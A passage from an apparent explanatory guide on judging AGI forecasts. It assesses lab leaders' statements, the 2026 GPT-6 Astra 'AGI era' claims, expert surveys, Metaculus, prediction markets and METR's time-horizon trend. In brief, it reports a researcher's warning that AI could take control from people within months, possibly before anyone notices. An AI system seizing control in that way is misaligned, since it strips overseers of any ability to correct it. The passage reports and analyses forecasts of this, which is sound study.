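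The group forecasts automated coding and superintelligence as separate events, so neither date in the supposed revision was for "AGI". The article also gave no range of dates, although Lifland's extended to 2085 at the 90% level. It presented a January revision as news nine months later, when the same authors had already reported that progress was faster than they had thought in February.

### Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over to AGI?

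Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, so an obvious substitute is to ask the people who do best on questions that resolve within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to test this approach. So far, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions has had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks to humanity, so knowing who forecasts best in the short term does not help in choosing among those views. This evidence is limited because the long-run questions were about catastrophes by 2100, not the date of AGI, and participants were so close in accuracy that any correlation would have been hard to detect.

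Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned of "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. In AGI forecasting, people can predict a benchmark score two years ahead mostly by judging whether a trend will continue. To predict AGI, they must also judge what high scores imply for everything the benchmark leaves out, and predicting scores well gives them no practice at that.

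Forecasters have recently made errors in both directions on that second judgement. In 2025 models became excellent at mathematics but remained poor at organising an event, which disappointed people who had treated mathematical reasoning as a sign of general competence. But Todd had also assumed that an AI that could solve hard problems with known answers would still be a long way from making new discoveries, and within about a year AI was making them.

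The tournament's four AI benchmark questions also provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because one unexpectedly fast trend in language models raised all four results. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. Those figures overstate how badly both groups did, and it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors on AI as one large mistake than as four.

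That mistake was still about the subject in question, so it is reasonable to trust their dates for AGI less, particularly where those dates assume slow progress. The most optimistic forecasters of 2025 have been right about benchmarks, but only over a short period, and they have no more experience of AGI than anyone else, so their record is not enough to make their forecasts decisive.

The tournament's one question about AGI asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does not, their Brier scores (squared errors) will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, too close to show which group understood AI better. If he does, both groups will have done badly, with scores of 0.98 and 0.83.

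## Weighing what laboratory leaders and prominent researchers say

Most of the AGI dates that reach the public come from the heads of AI laboratories and a few famous researchers. Some of them have seen systems that nobody outside their companies has seen, and Todd judges that company leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic. But many of them stand to gain from the dates they give.

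### What they have said

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known predictions about AI. By September 2026, the site had settled five of its 11 predictions, with one hit and four misses. But it deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", and some of its verdicts are debatable.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth shows the career advice was bad, but not how well software could read scans in 2021. Another miss is a January 2025 prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce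 that year (Fortune, 2025). No outcome could contradict "may", so scoring the prediction as a hit or a miss means little.

The Ledger counts one prediction as correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It credits this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, because of his bet against Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was at least 16%, while Christiano had said 8%. A forecast of 16% gets a Brier score of 0.71, and Christiano's gets 0.85. Lower scores are better, so Yudkowsky was closer, but he hadn't predicted that AI would win gold.

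These people also give dates for different events. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), Altman says he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Such models wouldn't have to be general. By August 2026 he was predicting AGI inside OpenAI by the end of the year, according to the newsletter Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports Christiano's latest warning, that AI could take control from people within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz points out that "timelines" can also mean the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could come before anyone notices a takeover.

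| Speaker and date | When | Event | Probability given | Outcome by December 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Within five years | Deep learning does better than radiologists | None; "completely obvious" | Missed, judging by jobs | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Christiano, 2022 | By 2025 | AI wins Olympiad gold | 8% | Happened in July 2025 | His published prediction |
| Hinton, May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | AI more intelligent than people | None; "without much confidence" | Range starts in 2028 | His Twitter account |
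| Shane Legg, October 2023 | By 2028 | Human-level AGI | 50% | Open | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| Yann LeCun, March 2024 | At least a decade, probably much more | Human-level AI | None | Open | Lex Fridman's podcast |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | By the end of 2025 | AI smarter than any single human | "Probably" | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | Two to three years | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | None | Range starts in January 2027 | Kanchwala |
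| Amodei, March 2025 | Three to six months | AI writes 90% of code | None | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Demis Hassabis, March 2025 | Five to ten years | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | None | Open | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Altman, September 2025 | By 2030 | Models that do things people cannot | None; otherwise "very surprised" | Open | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | None | Range starts in 2030 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
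| Altman, August 2026 | By the end of 2026 | A system inside OpenAI that he would call AGI | None | Due 31 December | Latent Space |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | None | Open | Kanchwala |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Six to 12 months | AI takeover becomes possible | None | Open | Mowshowitz |

Only two of the 14 statements include a numerical probability. Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had given nearly the same date on his blog in 2011, so his estimate hardly changed in 12 years. When he repeated it in 2023, he joked that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, even though he had given only a 50% probability.

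### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI's leaders spent much of 2026 saying that AGI had nearly arrived, or had arrived in some sense. Early in the year, Sam Altman told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still need many "medium-sized breakthroughs". Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, disagreed with the original claim, saying, "I don't think we are anywhere close" (*Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, 2026).

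In July Altman told a podcast that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. He added that he was perhaps too confident about the company's progress and coming models, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of the interview. The same month, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he thought AI had reached the "singularity", which the article defines as AI surpassing humans. Taken literally, his statements mean he thought in July that AI had surpassed humans, and in August that AI matching them was still up to four months away.

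In an interview on 24 August, summarised in Chinese by 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), Altman said he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry as soon as it came out in 2023. It didn't, because people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools, and he concluded that everyone had been too optimistic about timing. That same week, *TIME* published Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), the interview in which Altman gave his year-end date for AGI. By early September he had also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

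OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters at a briefing that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left others to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

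In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, an essay for teachers, Bauschard (2026) reads this as a historical claim that people may later date the start of an era to Astra. He points out that none of it amounts to "We have measured AGI and Astra passed."

#### When the forecaster is also the judge

In August, Altman predicted that he would call something AGI by the end of the year. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect an internal system, and he alone decides what to call it, so he is partly predicting his own choice of words. If he uses the term in December, he will have been right, and if he doesn't, he has already said that it is irrelevant. These statements could all be honest, but no outcome would oblige him to admit an error.

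Brockman was judging his own company's product on the day it went on sale, and he could choose from more than one definition of AGI. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is vaguer than the one in its charter. Bauschard thinks the public evidence for Astra falls short of the charter's standard because it shows large advances in using computers and learning quickly, but not that Astra outperforms humans at most paid work.

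Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended for years on whether OpenAI had declared AGI. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* noted in January 2025 that this gave OpenAI a financial reason to adjust its definition. Under terms that the two companies agreed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have had to verify a declaration. If AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract, as Brockman said, OpenAI has lost a reason to declare AGI early, but it can now use the word without outside verification.

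#### Who disagreed, and why

Brockman had pointed to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system solves unfamiliar problems, and declared the test "saturated". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of intelligence. He said he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. His objection is a good one against the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but it is weaker if AGI only has to do most paid work.

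Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the concept itself. She asked which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it against. But if no one can measure AGI, no one can show that it hasn't arrived either, so her argument is a reason to withhold a verdict rather than to answer "no".

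In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) interviewed people who had used the term "AGI" long before OpenAI did. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. That hardly counts against it, since matching a successful AI researcher would satisfy several definitions of AGI. His stronger objection was that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes instead that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were general though not very good.

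Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

### What insiders know and what they want

A laboratory's leaders know things about the next year that outsiders have to guess. They have used the next model, and they know how many chips they have ordered, when the next training run starts and which methods have worked in small trials. Axios reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site and held it back for extra safety tests. OpenAI's executives had therefore long known that a much larger model was coming and why it was late.

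Their knowledge also helps them predict when they will meet their own targets. OpenAI had aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and in August its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra was that system. Latent Space called this "right on target". Meeting the target is good evidence that OpenAI can plan a year ahead, although here too the company judged its own success. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders have given insiders too little credit. In November many forecasters brought their dates forward after METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a report on progress inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz asked why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

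Inside knowledge is less useful for predictions further into the future. No one can test a model that hasn't been built, or tell from purchase orders which research problems will prove hard. An executive's prediction for next spring therefore deserves much more weight than the same executive's prediction for the next decade, even if the executive sounds equally confident about both.

Leaders' interests matter whether the date they predict is near or far. When Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Futurism remarked that this fitted the company's pitch to investors that it could build economically valuable AI with enough money and computing power. An early date also helps with recruitment, because ambitious researchers want to be where AGI happens. It can serve a political aim too. Christiano wants a pause in AI development until alignment and security are in much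 better shape, and a pause is easier to argue for if the danger is months away. He may well have reached his date before he settled on that policy, but a listener can't tell from the date alone.

Commercial interests don't always bias forecasts in the expected direction. In Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Altman guesses that AGI will come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less". A company that wants excited investors and calm governments might well prefer AGI to seem near and undramatic. The rule that executives exaggerate is too simple here, because Altman could be exaggerating how soon AGI will come while understating what it means.

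Journalists then choose which words to repeat, so someone who is usually cautious can become known for one bold statement. Brockman hedged several times at the Astra briefing, but Siegler predicted that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era", and Axios and Information Age both built their headlines around that phrase.

Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he left to found a company that takes a different approach. If language models succeed, he will have been wrong and his company will lose some of its appeal. Goertzel runs a foundation with its own plans for AGI, and Bach leads a research institute devoted to machine consciousness. Nadella's company, Microsoft, had a contract under which it could lose rights if AGI was reached, which gave it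 a reason to be slow to recognise AGI. These interests don't make the sceptics' objections wrong, but a reader who discounts Altman's dates for self-interest should discount LeCun's claims in a similar way.

### From a public claim to a forecast

A reader can turn such a statement into a usable forecast in five steps:

1. Find the original words, and what event they refer to.
2. Write the claim as a probability by a date.
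3. Look for earlier versions of it.
4. Note what the speaker stands to gain.
5. Adjust for how such claims have turned out before.

Hassabis's October 2026 statement is a good test case for this because he is well informed, has made similar predictions before and has said roughly what he means by AGI.

The date comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Kanchwala summarises. The direct quotations are "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". The range of two to three years appears only in paraphrase, so it may be the reporter's rounding. Counting from October 2026, it runs from late 2028 to late 2029. He is forecasting AGI by his own strict standard, which requires every human cognitive ability.

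Hassabis gave no probability for this range. People who say "two to three years" usually think the event is more likely than not within three years, but they rarely mean 95%. A reasonable reading is 60% by October 2029, but that number is the reader's guess about what he believes.

At a London briefing in March 2025, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, which meant 2030 to 2035. According to the *Journal* profile, earlier in 2026 he was saying three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031. Kanchwala warns that other outlets report longer ranges from the Davos meeting in January and a summit in India in February. At Davos, Hassabis had stood by a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. So the sequence of five to ten years, then three to five, then two to three leaves out some of what he said in between.

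Much of the apparent movement is real, though. The midpoint of his range fell from seven and a half years away to two and a half in 19 months. About 1.6 of those five years passed between the two forecasts, and the other 3.4 reflect a change of mind, which moved the midpoint from September 2032 to April 2029. Someone whose midpoint has moved by more than three years in 19 months probably shouldn't trust a range only one year wide. If he also expects to keep "updating nearer", he should move his date now, because a forecast should include every change its author already expects.

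Google sells AI and competes with OpenAI for staff and attention, so Hassabis has some reason to sound close to the goal. He also has a reason to keep the definition strict, since under a strict definition OpenAI hasn't won. His views on regulation are harder to interpret. He argues that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", yet in the same month he reportedly warned that the industry faced a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards rose. Because these interests conflict, they justify some caution about his date but not a large correction in either direction.

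None of Hassabis's AGI predictions is due yet, so any adjustment for past errors has to be based on other leaders' records. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promise takes one to three times as long as they say. We can apply this rule to a probability curve based on Hassabis's unadjusted forecast. That curve might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within one year, 20% within a year and a half, 35% within two years, 60% within three, 75% within four and a half, 85% within six and 90% within nine. The remaining 10% covers much later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

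If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the chance of AGI within three years is the chance he would give for a year and a half, which is 20%. If everything takes three times as long, it is his chance for one year, which is 10%. A reader with no idea which case applies can average these two figures with his original three-year estimate.

| AGI by | On his schedule | Twice as long | Three times as long | Average |
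|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2029 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| October 2032 | 85% | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| October 2035 | 90% | 75% | 60% | 75% |

The adjusted median date is around October 2031, at least two years after the end of the range reported in the headlines. The chance of AGI within his own three-year timeframe falls by half, to 30%, which is still high for something that would change so much.

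The calculation relies on Todd's rule, which comes from promises about the near future during a period of unusually fast progress. Delays may not grow in proportion when the target is years away. The calculation also gives the three cases equal weight, which is a judgement. Someone who thinks a threefold delay is implausible could drop that case, raising the chance of AGI by October 2029 to 40%, while someone who thinks today's methods will stall would add a slower one. Hassabis could settle the most uncertain number by stating his probability of AGI by October 2029.

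## Reading expert surveys and crowd forecasts

Hassabis stated no probability, so readers have to guess how confident he is. Surveys and forecasting websites ask many people for their probabilities, and most of those people have no company to promote. But the result depends on who answers, how the organisers word the question and how they combine the answers.

### How the AI Impacts survey works

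In October 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They described the subject only vaguely in the invitation, so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views on the future of AI, and offered $50 for taking part. Of those invited, 2,778 people (15%) answered. Most of the groups that Grace and colleagues compared responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but the views of the people who didn't answer are unknown.

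Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of the respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and a separate group of 774 about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within given numbers of years.

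Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, lists the median answer to each question.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
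| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

People who were asked to name a year put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away, while people who were asked to name a probability put it 40 years away. The same thing happened in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format gives more accurate answers, so they give both equal weight.

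To combine the two formats, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, which gave a probability for every future year. They used the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match three answers exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to that person's answers had 99.98%. When Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three answers, the combined result hardly changed.

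The method of combining the curves matters much more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. The average answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is therefore about 457,000 years. Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to very small probabilities than a plain average does. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the geometric mean is 3.2% and the plain average is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the geometric mean falls to 1.0%, while the plain average only falls to 5.05%. However, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

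Adamczewski therefore compared only the average and the median of the probabilities. When he pooled the HLMI and full-automation answers and took the median, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He says he has very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

### Why similar questions give dates 69 years apart

Using their own method, Grace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. Their 50% date for full automation of labour was 2116, compared with 2164. The results appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the respondents answered before reasoning models existed. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the survey as the most recent large survey of experts.

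Full automation should logically come no later than HLMI, yet respondents in all three surveys put it more than sixty years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first of these surveys, which had 352 respondents. The gap also appears in the raw answers in the table above, so the curve fitting didn't create it. Different people answered the two questions, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce the gap.

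Respondents may have thought of physical work or adoption by employers when they read "occupations". But the questions also differed in that only the HLMI group was supposed to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the average chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while the chance of full automation is only 20% in 2051. For disruption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a disaster serious enough to prevent automation by then.

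Before giving a date for full automation, the full-automation group also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs. The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. This is some evidence against the physical-work explanation, since people worried about manual skill would presumably have named more manual jobs.

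The 48-year change between the 2022 and 2023 dates for full automation reflects a smaller shift in opinion than its size suggests. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the average probability takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and another 733 years to reach 80%. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in people's probabilities moves the median date by decades.

People can quote the survey's HLMI date if they want an early forecast, or its full automation date if they want a late one. Academics mostly choose HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

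### How a median can hide two opposed camps

Suppose two panels of ten experts each give their median dates for AGI.

| Panel | Individual dates | Group median | Group median if the person with the latest date switches to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 2046, 2047, 2048, 2049, 2050, 2050, 2051, 2052, 2053, 2054 | 2050 | Between 2049 and 2050 |
| Divided | 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2068, 2070, 2075, 2080, 2090 | 2050 | Between 2031 and 2032 |

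Both panels have a median of 2050. Everyone in the first panel is within four years of that date. In the second, 2050 is the midpoint of the gap between an early camp and a late camp, and no forecast is within 17 years of it. If one member of the late camp joined the early camp, the second panel's median would move more than 18 years earlier. A newspaper could then report that experts had drastically revised their forecasts, even though nine out of ten hadn't changed their minds.

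The real full-automation answers look somewhat like the divided panel. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The HLMI answers were also widely spread, but did not split as distinctly into two groups. Across both questions combined, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

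Researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree about when HLMI will arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it asks the same people new questions every month for three years. *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also took part.

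When AI Impacts draws a new sample, the average can change because different people reply. LEAP can instead track how the same people's forecasts change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so many of the changes cancelled out.

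The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's latest AGI dates, which come from its eighth wave in April and May 2026. The next two waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, focused on AI's dangers and benefits. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This standard is easier to meet than HLMI, which allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

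The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The assumption is easy to miss because the Forecasting Research Institute states it in the text but not in the heading, which mentions only "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The probability then reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people, but it is a better reading than "experts expect AGI by 2050".

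AGI counts as having arrived once more than half the panel's members agree that it has. This gives the forecast a named judge, which most AGI forecasts lack, but members have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

An earlier LEAP question asked members what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and that most of the rest will choose "moderate", thinks there is almost no chance that the panel as a whole will judge progress rapid.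 The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper on the project, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts. A clear example is whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave this a chance of 30% or less, while another quarter gave it 81% or more. The median forecast for 2027 was only 10%, but OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026.

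LEAP's short-term questions should eventually show whose judgement to trust. In the eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed three weeks later, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

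### Metaculus

Anyone can join Metaculus and submit a forecast. For a question about a date, each user draws a curve showing how likely each date is, and the site combines the curves into one forecast, giving recent submissions more weight. Users can revise their curves at any time. Metaculus scores the curves once the question resolves, but users don't win or lose money.

Forecasts on the site's two best-known AGI questions have changed a lot since 2020. The table includes forecasts that Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI, saved in early 2026, and a figure from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

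| When | Median for the first general AI system | Median for the weakly general system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | About 2051 | Sarma and colleagues; The Decoder |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | August 2027 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
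| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 | Metaculus |

In the latest of these forecasts, about 1,900 people predicted when the first general AI system would arrive. They gave a one-in-four chance that it would come before late March 2028 and the same chance that it would come after October 2036. The median may have moved since. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

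The latest Metaculus median for the first general AI system is about 17 years earlier than the HLMI date, partly because passing a few specific tests is easier than outdoing people at every task. But the forecast also depends on whether anyone runs the tests, which include assembling a model car. A company with a very capable model might see no reason to connect it to robot hands.

The site's forecasts also don't fit together well. About 360 users predicted the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence, with a median of 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the much less demanding general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added, and a superintelligence might lack the robot hardware that the general question requires. But a different and much smaller group answered the superintelligence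 question, and nothing makes its forecasts agree with the larger group's.

Another weakness is that the general AI question stays open until December 2199 unless the event happens first. Users may wait years for a score, so they have little incentive to correct a careless forecast, especially one about the distant future. Those who do update their forecasts probably follow AI most closely, and their views may be unusual.

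A survey's results can depend heavily on who takes part. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project says that respondents to its previous open survey mostly expected human-level AI fairly soon. That doesn't show they were wrong, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey's questions about 2025 as those who expected it later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recommends looking at AI researchers in general, as Grace and colleagues did, to reduce the bias from asking only people who chose to work on AGI.

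### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins an election and trades at 60 cents, the price implies roughly a 60% chance of winning. Someone who thinks the true chance is 80% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Anyone who is confident that the price is wrong has a reason to correct it.

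This works much less well for AGI, because the money is tied up for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and a trader thinks the chance is 60%. The trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, so $1 in nine years is worth about 70 cents now. A 60% chance of it is worth 42 cents, and the trader won't buy above that price. Betting against AGI has a 40% chance of paying $1, which is worth 28 cents today, so the trader will only do that if the contract costs more than 72 cents. This trader therefore has no reason to correct a price anywhere between 42 and 72 cents.

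Some exchanges reduce the problem by paying interest on money held in bets. Traders can also sell before the deadline, but they may struggle to find a buyer in a market where few people trade. In such a market, one person with a few thousand dollars can also move the price considerably. Traders who think AGI would probably end in catastrophe have little reason to bet on it, since they wouldn't expect to enjoy the winnings.

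The rules for settling the bet matter as much as they do on Metaculus. A simple rule is to use a company's own announcement, but then people are forecasting what the company will say. Metaculus tried this with a question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The question resolved "no". The same question about GPT-6 Astra would have been very hard to settle because Brockman hedged.

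### What a survey can and cannot support

Surveys are good evidence about the range of expert opinion. If a quarter of researchers give automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter give it more than 60%, then experts don't agree on a date. Anyone who is certain that AGI will come by 2030, or that it won't come this century, has to explain why so many informed people disagree.

Surveys can also show which way opinion is moving, if the question stays the same. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, crowd forecasts and computer models have all shifted towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the case for earlier dates. It does so only a little, because the forecasters all read the same news about the same models, and often one another's forecasts. The direction can also depend on the question. The HLMI date moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023,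 but the dates for 15 of the 18 narrower milestones that Grace and colleagues tracked from 2016 moved later.

Unlike the probability in a weather forecast, "50% by 2047" can't be checked against a record of past results. Surveying more people would reduce the random error in that date but wouldn't remove the effect of the question's format. If Grace and colleagues had asked everyone to name years, their date for high-level machine intelligence would have been about 2040. Asking everyone for probabilities instead would have moved it to about 2057.

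## Projecting a date from trends and models

Unlike survey respondents, people who build a forecasting model have to write down their assumptions, so a reader can change one and see how far the date moves. The simplest models extend a single trend line, while more elaborate ones simulate how researchers, computing power and AI itself combine to produce better AI.

### Extending the time horizon

The most widely used trend line tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. Kwa and colleagues at the evaluation group METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on 170 tasks, mainly in software and research engineering, and gave the same tasks to 13 models released between 2019 and 2025.

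As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour one. The hours are the person's, and the model might finish in minutes.

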